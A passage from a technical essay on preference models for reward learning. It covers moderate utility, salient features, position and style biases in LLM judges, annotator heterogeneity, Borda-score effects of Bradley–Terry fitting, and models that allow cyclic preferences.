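q(i, j) = F((u_i − u_j) / d(i, j)).

The distance d(i, j) measures how different the two options are. It is zero only between an option and itself, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from i to k is never longer than the distance through j. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.1 units, the two Paris trips are 0.04 apart, and Paris and Rome are 2 apart. With a Gaussian link, Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris with probability Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, and beats Rome with probability Φ(0.05), or 52%.

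He and Natenzon prove that a finite table of probabilities fits this formula if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity. Their version of the condition is slightly stricter than the usual one, though no one could distinguish the two using a finite data set. If i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 80% of the time, the usual version requires i to beat k at least 60% of the time, while theirs requires more than 60%. Their version allows equality only when all three probabilities are the same.

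One half of the proof is short. Write r(i, j) for the ratio (u_i − u_j) / d(i, j), and suppose that i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, so neither ratio is negative. Then

u_i − u_k = r(i, j)·d(i, j) + r(j, k)·d(j, k) ≥ min(r(i, j), r(j, k)) · [d(i, j) + d(j, k)].

The bracket is at least d(i, k) by the triangle inequality, so dividing by d(i, k) shows that r(i, k) is at least the smaller of the other two ratios. Applying F then gives the condition on probabilities. Without the triangle inequality, the formula would fit any table that satisfies weak transitivity.

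The condition is still restrictive. With five options, fewer than one in 17 of the probability orderings that weak transitivity allows also satisfy moderate transitivity. Moderate transitivity also rules out every cycle, so moderate utility cannot account for the cyclic preferences in the previous section.

The three emails to the professor pass the test. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 95% and A beats C 60%. Here are two of the many ways to fit them with a logistic link:

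| | d(B, C) | d(A, B) | d(A, C) | u_B − u_C | u_A − u_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1 | 13 | 13.7 | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| Second fit | 1 | 16 | 15.2 | 2.94 | 3.21 |

Both fits place B and C close together, which makes sense because B covers everything in C, and both place A far from the other two. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reading of 95% and 55% would make the estimated gap from C to B about 15 times as large as the gap from B to A, but in these fits the two gaps are nearly equal.

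The choice of fit also affects a practical decision. A chatbot that always writes B is better than one that writes A half the time and C half the time under the first fit, but worse under the second. Comparisons of the three emails can't show which fit is right, because both reproduce all three win rates exactly. Under moderate utility, the win rates therefore determine the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps between them, unless the modeller has some other way to determine the distances.

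Observed features can supply them. In Carroll and De Soete's "wandering vector" model, a person chooses by a weighted sum of features, but the weights vary from one occasion to the next. Someone may care more about museums on Monday and more about food on Tuesday. If each weight has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 around its average in θ, the perceived gap between i and j has mean θ·(x_i − x_j), and its standard deviation is the ordinary distance between the two feature vectors. The probability that i wins is therefore

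Φ(θ·(x_i − x_j) / ‖x_i − x_j‖).

This is a moderate utility model with the same features and the same number of weights as contextual LST. But adding entries to x would not turn one model into the other, because the distance is a feature of the pair.

### Features that stand out

A judge may also ignore some features. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two options only on the features that stand out in that pair. One version of their model takes the t features on which the two options differ most, adds up the weighted differences, and applies the logistic link to the sum, while the true ranking uses all the features.

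In an example with three new emails, t is 1, so only the largest difference counts. The weights are 1.2 for courtesy, 1 for clarity and 0.9 for detail.

| Email | Courtesy | Clarity | Detail | Utility on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.9 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |

Emails P and Q differ most in courtesy, so P wins 92% of the time. Q beats R on clarity 88% of the time, and R beats P on detail 86% of the time. These preferences form a strong cycle, although the judge has fixed weights and would rank the emails P, R, Q if it counted every feature.

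Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgements of how compact US legislative districts are. In one example, district A beat B 100% of the time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. In 48 triples of districts, all three pairs were compared and majorities favoured the first district over the second and the second over the third. Of these triples, 17 violated strong transitivity, 3 violated moderate transitivity and none violated weak transitivity. With about 55 comparisons per pair, chance could account for some of the violations, including the three of moderate transitivity, which moderate utility can't fit. The data therefore support the similarity effect more than they support cycles.

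They then trained the models on the pairwise choices to predict how people would rank several districts at once. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over seven test sets was 0.35 for the salient-feature model, 0.21 for Bradley–Terry with the same features, and 0.28 for a neural network that computes one utility per district. Letting the features vary between comparisons thus helped more than using a more flexible formula for utility. On a second data set, in which people compared shoes, the salient-feature model did no better than Bradley–Terry.

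The learner has to know the rule that selects the features, or at least guess its form and tune t. It also can't learn the weight of a feature that the rule never selects. If each comparison uses only one of d features, it provides information about only one weight, so the learner needs on the order of d² log d comparisons even when they are favourably spread.

Using features of the pair creates a more basic problem, because the model no longer contains a utility for each option. A model of the form F(θ·z), where z can be any description of the pair, may reproduce a cycle perfectly and still not indicate which option is best. The salient-feature model avoids this by assuming that the best option is the one that would win if every feature counted, which pairwise choices alone can't confirm. The district data give that assumption some support, since people who ranked many districts at once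 reversed the pairwise majority for 4 of the 20 pairs that appeared in both kinds of data. For those four pairs, a developer has to decide whether to believe the pairwise majority or the rankings.

### Order of presentation

Language models that act as judges often change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, without allowing ties. The verdict depended on the order in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

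Other judges do much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges by how far one position's share of wins is from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, and was generally smaller for frontier and reasoning models.

A judge with little average order bias can still reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because it may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in replications of political science studies. Swapping the order changed about 9% of verdicts in each of two studies, although the judge favoured the second statement by an average of only 3.6 percentage points in one and had almost no average lean in the other. Randomness explains little of this, since repeating identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time.

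Order is easier to deal with than similarity. If i appears first, the modeller can write

q(i, j) = F(u_i − u_j + b),

where b is the advantage of the first position. *DIAL* (2026) traces this extension of Bradley–Terry to work from 1977. The position term describes the pair, but each option keeps a single utility, and the developer can remove the term when computing rewards. Estimating b requires varying the order. If one chatbot's answers always came first, its quality and the advantage of its position would be impossible to separate. And if the advantage changes from question to question, a single b per judge isn't enough.

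Many evaluators instead show each pair in both orders and average the results. This preserves the ranking of the options but shrinks the estimated gaps between them. Suppose the true gap is 1 on the logistic scale and being shown first adds 2. The better answer wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. On the same scale, a 61% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. *OSCAR* (2026) finds the same shrinkage in real data. After averaging over both orders, the estimated sensitivity to quality was 54% of the position-adjusted figure for one judge and 71% for another. A developer who combined several judges this way would give too little weight to those with a strong position bias, even if they were good at recognising quality.

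### Distracting style

A judge may also respond to qualities it has been told to ignore. *Pairwise or Pointwise* tests whether this happens more when a language model compares two answers than when it scores them one at a time. The researchers used four open-weight judges, two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. In pairwise tests, the judge compared the answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In pointwise tests, it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

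The main experiment used answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots:

1. The judge compared or scored two answers, which established a baseline preference.
2. Another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change or correct any facts.
3. The judge evaluated the pair again, and the researchers counted how often its preference changed.

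| Judge | Changed preferences, pairwise | Changed preferences, pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. Some of the changes may be reasonable, because a clearer or more courteous answer can be better even with the same facts. Coarse scores are also naturally stable. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, but its scores wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

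A second experiment addresses both objections. It used prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed all the rules, pointwise scores were identical in 85–93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%. When one answer broke one or two rules and sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply but pointwise accuracy hardly changed, so the pointwise scores were still sensitive to real failures.

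This seems to conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments, in which people made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring. But those experiments mostly measured random error, while this one measures a systematic bias towards style. When two answers are equally good by the stated criterion, a comparison draws attention to whatever else differs. Pointwise scores also depend on presentation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when prompts asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

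Adding features to x can help control for style, because assertiveness and length are properties of each answer. The learner can estimate weights for these features and then leave them out when it computes the reward. *OSCAR* does something similar for length and for a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. The correction works only if the modeller has measured the relevant style and can separate it from quality. If assertive answers also tend to be more accurate, and no feature records accuracy, the weight on assertiveness will include some of the value of accuracy.

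### Decoys

Extra options can also change a choice. A 1982 study by Huber, Payne and Puto, cited by He and Natenzon, found that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the existing options, can make people more likely to choose that existing option. Under an ordinary utility model, an extra option can reduce the existing options' shares of choices but can't increase any of them.

*Pairwise or Pointwise* reports a related effect in language models. Two Llama 3 judges, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, ranked answers A and B together with a third answer. Replacing the third answer reversed the order of A and B in 7–11% of cases when the third answer came last, and in 14–17% when it came first. The larger model was more stable and also produced fewer cycles in pairwise tests, 7.6% against 10.8%.

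No feature of A or B can represent the influence of a third answer. A developer can avoid the problem by showing judges only two answers at a time, although they may still remember earlier ones. The developer can instead include the whole set of visible answers in the model, but then an answer again no longer has a single utility.

### An unrecorded judge

If half the students like long emails and the other half like short ones equally strongly, every comparison between a long and a short email will split 50–50. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this case to prove that binary comparisons can't identify the mix of annotator types when each person answers only once. In terms of contextual LST, half the people have weights θ and half have −θ, so the probability that i wins is

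½F(θ·(x_i − x_j)) + ½F(−θ·(x_i − x_j)) = ½.

The data look the same for every value of θ, including zero, so contextual LST with a weight of zero on length fits perfectly even though it is wrong about every student. Adding more students or testing for transitivity wouldn't help.

Mixtures can also hide which option has the higher average utility. Suppose email A beats email B 55% of the time under the logistic link. Perhaps every student slightly prefers A, with a gap of 0.2. Or perhaps 60% prefer A with a gap of 2.4 and 40% prefer B with a gap of 8. Both populations produce the same 55%, but in the second, B is ahead by an average of 1.76 units. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, for any continuous link. (Standard training ranks the answers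 by Borda score instead.)

Asking each person to choose among three options reveals much more. Suppose students choose among a short, a medium and a long email, with lengths coded as −1, 0 and 1, and each student's weight on length is either 2 or −2. The three-option version of Bradley–Terry gives each option a probability proportional to e^u.

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
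| Half like long emails, half like short ones | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

One choice per student is now enough to distinguish the two populations. A student who picks the medium email prefers it to the other two, so the choice combines two comparisons by the same person. When different people make each binary comparison, we can't tell which preferences occur together in one person.

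Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper by Fox and co-authors. If infinitely many people each make one choice among three or more options, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. The result assumes the logistic form, linear utilities, and features that vary freely around zero. People's weights must also be independent of the options they see, which would not hold if, for example, doctors received most of the medical questions.

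They also ran a simulation with three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each simulated person made one choice, and a clustering method trained a separate model for each type it found. For the two opposite types, the best-matching models ranked answers correctly 52% and 55% of the time with binary choices, and 58% of the time for both types with three-way choices. Models trained with the true types and more data reached 76% and 77%. The third option helped, but one choice per person was still far from enough in practice. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in any three-way choice.

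### Asking the same person again

A developer who wants to keep binary comparisons can collect several from each person. If a person's comparisons span the d-dimensional feature space and the win rates are known, that person's weights can be determined. For a reward model with thousands of features, this would take far more answers than most annotators give.

Repeating a question is a cheaper way to find out what a disagreement means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50–50 split can have quite different causes, which anonymous forced choices can't tell apart:

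| Cause of the split | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random but never reports a tie | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The difference between the two disagreement rates measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. This calculation assumes that people answer the repeated question afresh. If they remember their first answer and stick to it, random choices will look like firm preferences. A "no preference" button lets people report ties that would otherwise be hidden.

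Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO. An exact method is possible with one label from every type of person for each pair. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that a unanimous vote favours option i over j is F(sum of the types' utility gaps, i minus j). Suppose two types prefer i with a gap of 1 and a third prefers j with a gap of 3. The majority favours i, but the gaps add up to −1, so j wins 73% of the unanimous votes.

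The votes are unanimous only about 9% of the time in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact method of this kind must discard every pair with a disagreement. In a test with simulated preferences about length, unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels.

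The developer can therefore repair the model by recording who made each choice and combining the judge's identity or type with the features of the answers. Each type then gets its own weights, and contextual LST can hold within each type. When a user's type is unknown, the chatbot must still average the types' utilities. That average needs a common unit, just as trade-offs between prompts do. Without one, the group that chooses more consistently gets more influence.

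## What does a fitted reward mean when the model is wrong?

A reward model returns a utility for every option, even if no utilities could explain people's choices. In that case, the fitted numbers only summarize win rates, and they depend on which pairs people compared.

### Matching the totals

If no utilities fit people's choices exactly, more data brings the maximum-likelihood estimates closer to what *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls the best transitive approximation. "Best" means the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts results drawn from another.

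Suppose people compare options i and j n_ij times, and i wins a share q(i, j) of these comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, raising u_i slightly changes the log-likelihood of each win by 1 − F(u_i − u_j) and of each loss by −F(u_i − u_j). The pair therefore contributes n_ij · [q(i, j) − F(u_i − u_j)] to the slope. At the maximum, the slope is zero for every option i:

Σ_j n_ij · q(i, j) = Σ_j n_ij · F(u_i − u_j).

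The left side is the number of comparisons option i won, and the right side is the number the model predicts. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits these balance equations to a 1979 paper by Fienberg.

If Bradley–Terry is correct, the true utilities give the right win rate for every pair, so the equations hold however often people compare each pair. If the model is wrong, the equations can hold only in total, with the errors on individual pairs cancelling out. For example, an option may win more often than predicted against one rival and less often against another.

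The win totals used to fit a Bradley–Terry model don't record cycles. Suppose the data contain one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A. Reversing all three results still leaves each option with one win from these comparisons, so the fit is the same. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber that gives the converse. If each option has a strength, and the win totals contain all the information in the data about the strengths, then the model must be Bradley–Terry.

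### Equal sampling gives the Borda order

If people compare every pair equally often, an option's win total is proportional to its Borda score. When one option has a higher fitted utility than another, the model predicts that it will win more than half of their comparisons and do better against each remaining option, so its predicted win total is also higher. Predicted and actual totals match, so the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda score.

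For the three emails to the professor, the Borda scores are 0.70 for B, 0.575 for A and 0.225 for C. The fitted utilities, in the same order, are 1.43, 1.06 and 0. The reward model predicts that B beats A 59% of the time, but A wins 55% of their comparisons. The model ranks A second even though A beats both other emails and the preferences contain no cycle.

The order changes if people compare A and B often enough. If they compare them exactly 3.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs, the fitted utilities of A and B are equal. Above that ratio, A ranks first.

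### A cycle whose winner depends on the sampling

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. If people compare every pair equally often, each option wins half its comparisons, and the three fitted utilities are equal.

Suppose instead that people compare A with B eight times as often as each other pair. In every ten comparisons, A wins 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 times against B and 0.3 times against C, for a total of 5.9. By symmetry, C lies midway between A and B, so the gap Δ = u_A − u_B must satisfy

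8F(Δ) + F(Δ/2) = 5.9,

which gives Δ ≈ 0.68.

| | True win rate | Fitted, equal sampling | Fitted, A–B eight times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 42% |

A now ranks first, although C beats it 70% of the time. Comparing B with C eight times as often would put B first, and doing the same for C and A would put C first. Even comparing A with B only twice as often as the other pairs gives a gap of 0.32 between their fitted rewards. More data in the same proportions would only make these estimates more precise.

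In RLHF, a chatbot often writes both answers in each pair, so how often it writes each answer determines how often each pair is compared. A chatbot that writes A and B 47% of the time each and C 6% of the time produces the eight-to-one ratio. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that if a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to one policy's answers gets any pair's probability wrong, fitting to some other policy that can produce the same answers would give different reward gaps. Their proof makes one answer in the mispredicted pair more common, which gives the error on that pair more weight, so the old utilities no longer satisfy the balance equations.

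This could make repeated training cycle through A, B and C. Suppose training on the reward that favours A leads the chatbot to write A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A new batch of comparisons would then pair A with B, and A with C, eight times as often as B with C. In the new fit, C has the highest reward, 0.58 above A. If the chatbot then writes mostly C, B comes first in the next fit, and if it then writes mostly B, A comes first again.

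DPO omits the reward model but still has the problem, because its loss comes from substituting a formula for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains. A model that takes both answers as input and predicts the winner can represent the cycle directly, and Nash learning starts from such a model.

Near-duplicates can also change the winner. If the list contains two almost identical versions of B, and people compare every pair equally often, A has two opponents it usually beats instead of one. Its Borda score rises to 0.57, and it ranks first. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that the standard method, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large utilities, is not robust to near-duplicates. They propose weighting each option according to its similarity to the others, and prove that adding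 near-duplicates then has little effect on the fitted reward.

The fitted reward also depends on the mix of annotators. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people choosing among three options. Each type cares about only one pair of options, and together their preferences form a cycle. With equal numbers of each type, all three options get the same reward. Option 1 ranks first if the first type makes up 32% of annotators and the others 34% each, but option 2 ranks first if the first type makes up 35% and the others 32.5% each. Between those two mixes, a chatbot that only maximised the reward would switch completely from option 1 to option 2.

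### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the annotator was told to apply. They prove that under equal sampling, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda score after averaging over the hidden context, with or without a penalty on large utilities.

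A Borda score can differ greatly from average utility. The motivating example in "Distributional Preference Learning" is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The grant matters a great deal to the other users, but RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

One might hope that the two measures agree at least when the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample:

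| Share of people | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Option 1 beats each rival 60% of the time and has more than twice the average utility of option 2. But option 2 wins 90% of the time against option 3, so the fitted reward ranks option 2 first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda score is an average of percentiles across people, where each person's percentile is the share of options they like less. Nobody can gain influence by having very strong preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Unlike average utility, percentiles don't require a common unit of utility across people.

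The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the table, the 60% who like option 1 best could make it rank first by claiming to prefer option 3 to option 2. If slightly more than one in six of them did so, option 2 would beat option 3 less than 80% of the time, and option 2's Borda score would fall below 0.60.

Some hidden context is harmless. If it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's utility, LST holds, and under mild conditions the fitted order matches the order of average utilities. This is true even if the noise doesn't produce the logistic link.

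Equal sampling matters here too, because the wrong link function can reverse the order of two options when some pairs are never compared. Suppose the true win rate is ½ plus half the utility gap. Option A is 0.65 above X, so it beats X 82.5% of the time. Option B is 0.35 above Y, and Y is 0.35 above X, so B beats Y 67.5% of the time and Y beats X at the same rate. B is better than A because it is 0.70 above X. If people compare only these three pairs, Bradley–Terry reproduces all three win rates exactly but puts A 1.55 above X and B only 1.46 above X.

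### Learning a distribution instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)).

A second, "categorical" version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced levels of utility. The developer can treat a wide distribution as a warning that some hidden context may affect how people judge the answer.

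They tested the method on a public dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Reward models trained on this dataset could tell from the prompt which criterion applied, so the researchers hid the criterion by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and gave them pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

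| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

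The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide distribution, so its cautious score is low. Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions preferred unsafe answers more often than the standard model did when they used the mean.

The method also detected that the training data mixed two criteria. In mean-and-variance models, the answers themselves explained a 0.77–0.89 share of the variation in utility after training on one criterion, but 0.53 after training on both. In categorical models, the share was 0.53–0.63 with one criterion and 0.41 with both.

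This is good evidence that the method can detect strong hidden context, but the researchers deliberately relabelled the data to make the context stronger than it was originally. They also tested only how the reward models judged existing answers, and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

Both versions treat the utilities of the two answers as independent draws, even though the same annotator judges both by the same criterion. The mean-and-variance version's denominator satisfies the triangle inequality, which makes it a moderate utility model, so it can't represent a cycle. The categorical version can represent some cycles, including the one among the three chatbots whose answers work like dice.

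### One set of weights for many people

Reward models that compute utility from features can make another kind of mistake, because they can't fit each option's utility separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward fitted to many people's choices can rank i below j even if everyone prefers i. In economics, a method that never does this satisfies Pareto optimality. The failure can occur even when each person chooses without noise according to a weighted sum of the same features. It affects a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

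Here is an example based loosely on their proof. For 80% of students, an email's utility is its length in hundreds of words plus its courtesy score. The other 20% care only about length and prefer shorter emails.

| Email | Words | Courtesy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Medium | 200 | 5 | 1.70 |
| Short | 100 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Short, revised | 90 | 0.2 | 0.51 |

Everyone prefers the revised short email to the original. The majority values the extra courtesy more than the ten lost words, and the minority is glad to lose them. The two groups disagree about every other pair. If every student compares all six pairs, the best-fitting weights are 0.54 per hundred words and 0.12 per point of courtesy, which rank the revised email last. To rank it above the original, a reward model would have to give courtesy more weight relative to length, but it would then predict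 the other five pairs less accurately. Those pairs involve much larger differences, so they largely determine the weights.

This could not happen if each email had its own utility and sampling were equal. Each student ranks the emails consistently, so an email that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score.

A more flexible formula fixes any particular example but doesn't remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference. The construction uses 8 options for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The paper proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. These examples require carefully placed options, so they don't show how often real reward models make such mistakes.

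Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The proof also assumes that at least two people have different preferences. A developer can rescale the differences to equal length, which makes a small revision count as much as a large one, but covering all directions evenly is much harder when answers have thousands of features.

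Even with this ideal dataset, the fitted reward can go against the majority on some pairs when another set of weights would match the majority on all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the reward should always follow the majority. If 51% of people want one set of weights and 49% want another, following the majority means ignoring the 49%, and a small shift in opinion would reverse the result.

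Ge and colleagues propose a different remedy that doesn't use a loss function. Their rule builds a ranking from the top down. It fills each position with the option that has the most majority wins, choosing only from options that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The ranking follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. But the rule uses only the direction of each majority and whether it is unanimous, so its output doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. A developer who needs that information would have to get it elsewhere.

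Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant to training that applies a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treats each principle as a voter. One answer could then be better than another by every principle and still get a lower reward.

### What happens to regret

The regret guarantees for CoLSTIM and similar algorithms compare the utility of the learner's choices with the highest utility available. If no utilities explain the pairwise preferences, this regret is undefined.

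Regret based on winning margins still makes sense if there is a Condorcet winner. Among the three emails, that is A, which beats B by five percentage points. Suppose a learner fits Bradley–Terry to equally sampled comparisons, ranks B first and shows B from then on. Its regret is then 0.05 per round, or 50,000 over a million rounds. A guarantee of order √T would require the average regret per round to approach zero, but here it stays at 0.05. The learner's confidence intervals don't show the mistake, because they measure only random error and shrink around the wrong values.

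A learner that keeps comparing the two leading options may correct itself. In this example, the fit puts A first once the learner has compared A and B more than 3.5 times as often as the other pairs. The theorems for these algorithms don't guarantee such a correction when the model is wrong. Putting A first would be a mistake if the developer wanted the option with the highest Borda score, because A's score is 0.125 lower than B's.

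The 70% cycle has no Condorcet winner, so this second kind of regret is undefined too. A developer could instead measure how far an option's loss rate against its strongest rival exceeds 50%. That margin is 20 percentage points for all three options, so a learner that settles on any of them incurs the same regret every round.

### Do small violations matter?

In practice, plain Bradley–Terry training works well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used only this loss to train eight reward models on 26 million selected pairs. One of its 8-billion-parameter models outperformed all earlier open reward models on each of seven benchmarks. Modified-loss variants of an older 27-billion-parameter model had lower average scores than the original, although the researchers caution that this may not apply to other models.

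This suggests that better data can matter more than a better loss. It is weaker evidence that preferences fit the model, because the benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model picks the answer already marked as better. On the benchmark of real human preferences, another of the 8-billion-parameter models agreed with people 70.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from people disagreeing with one another, but we can't tell how much from the score.

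Small violations can do only limited harm when there are few options. Suppose there are n options, people compare every pair equally often, and every true probability is within γ of some LST table. The errors change each Borda score by at most γ. If a rival beats the top-ranked option with probability 1/2 + m in the LST table, the rival's Borda score there is at least 2m/(n − 1) higher. The errors can offset a lead of at most 2γ, so m is at most (n − 1)γ. The rival's true probability of beating the top-ranked option is therefore at most 1/2 + nγ. With three options and errors of at most one percentage point, the top-ranked option can lose to a rival by no more than 53% to 47%.

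This guarantee becomes useless for long lists. Suppose a list has two strong answers, A and B, and 98 equally weak ones. A beats B 70% of the time and each weak answer 97% of the time, while B beats each weak answer 98% of the time. Every probability is within two percentage points of a Bradley–Terry table. But B's one-point advantages over 98 weak answers add up to more than A's advantage in the direct comparison, so if every pair is sampled equally often, the fitted reward ranks B above A. Comparing A with B about two and a half times as often as other pairs would correct the order.

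*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a threshold for γ, the largest error in any Bradley–Terry probability. Below the threshold, the number of comparisons needed to identify the best of n options is of order n log n / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between scores. Just above it, the number jumps to at least order n²/γ², the same growth with n that can occur under weak transitivity alone. The result doesn't bound the loss from continuing to use the wrong model.

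*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for preference learning that still hold when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The guarantees include extra terms for the approximation error, which collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove.

A developer can measure the violation directly if the comparisons form closed loops. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. For the three emails they are 0.20, 2.94 and −0.41, which add up to 2.74. Spreading this total evenly over the three pairs gives a cyclic part of 0.91 per pair. Subtracting it leaves log-odds that are consistent with utilities, with B 0.71 above A and 2.03 above C. The *Covariate-Assisted* paper builds a model on this kind of decomposition to estimate the cyclic part along with the utilities. But most preference datasets have too few comparisons per prompt for this check.

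## What can a learner aim for when preferences form cycles?

Even when preferences form cycles, a learner can aim for a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over options that no other option or lottery beats more than half the time. To find one, the learner needs a model that can represent cycles, which rules out models that assign each option a single utility.

### A score for every pair

The alternative is to give each pair of options a score s(i, j) and set q(i, j) = F(s(i, j)). Swapping the options must flip the sign, so s(j, i) = −s(i, j), which makes the table of scores skew-symmetric. An LST model is the special case in which s(i, j) = u_i − u_j.

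If every score can vary freely, the table fits any preferences but predicts nothing about pairs that nobody has compared. A useful model needs some structure. Suppose each option has two numbers, a and b, and

s(i, j) = a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j.

If b is 1 for every option, the score is a_i − a_j, which is ordinary LST. But the same formula can produce a cycle. If each option is drawn as an arrow with coordinates (a, b), the score is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart, give a score of 0.87 at each step around the circle, so under the logistic link each option beats the next 70% of the time. Adding several such scores, each with its own pair of numbers per option, gives more complicated tables.

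In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) estimate such a table without fixing the number of patterns in advance. They choose the scores that make the observed results most probable, subject to a cap on the table's nuclear norm, the combined strength of all its patterns. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the scores to raise this probability. If an adjustment pushes the table over the cap, the algorithm weakens every pattern by the same amount and drops those that reach zero. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

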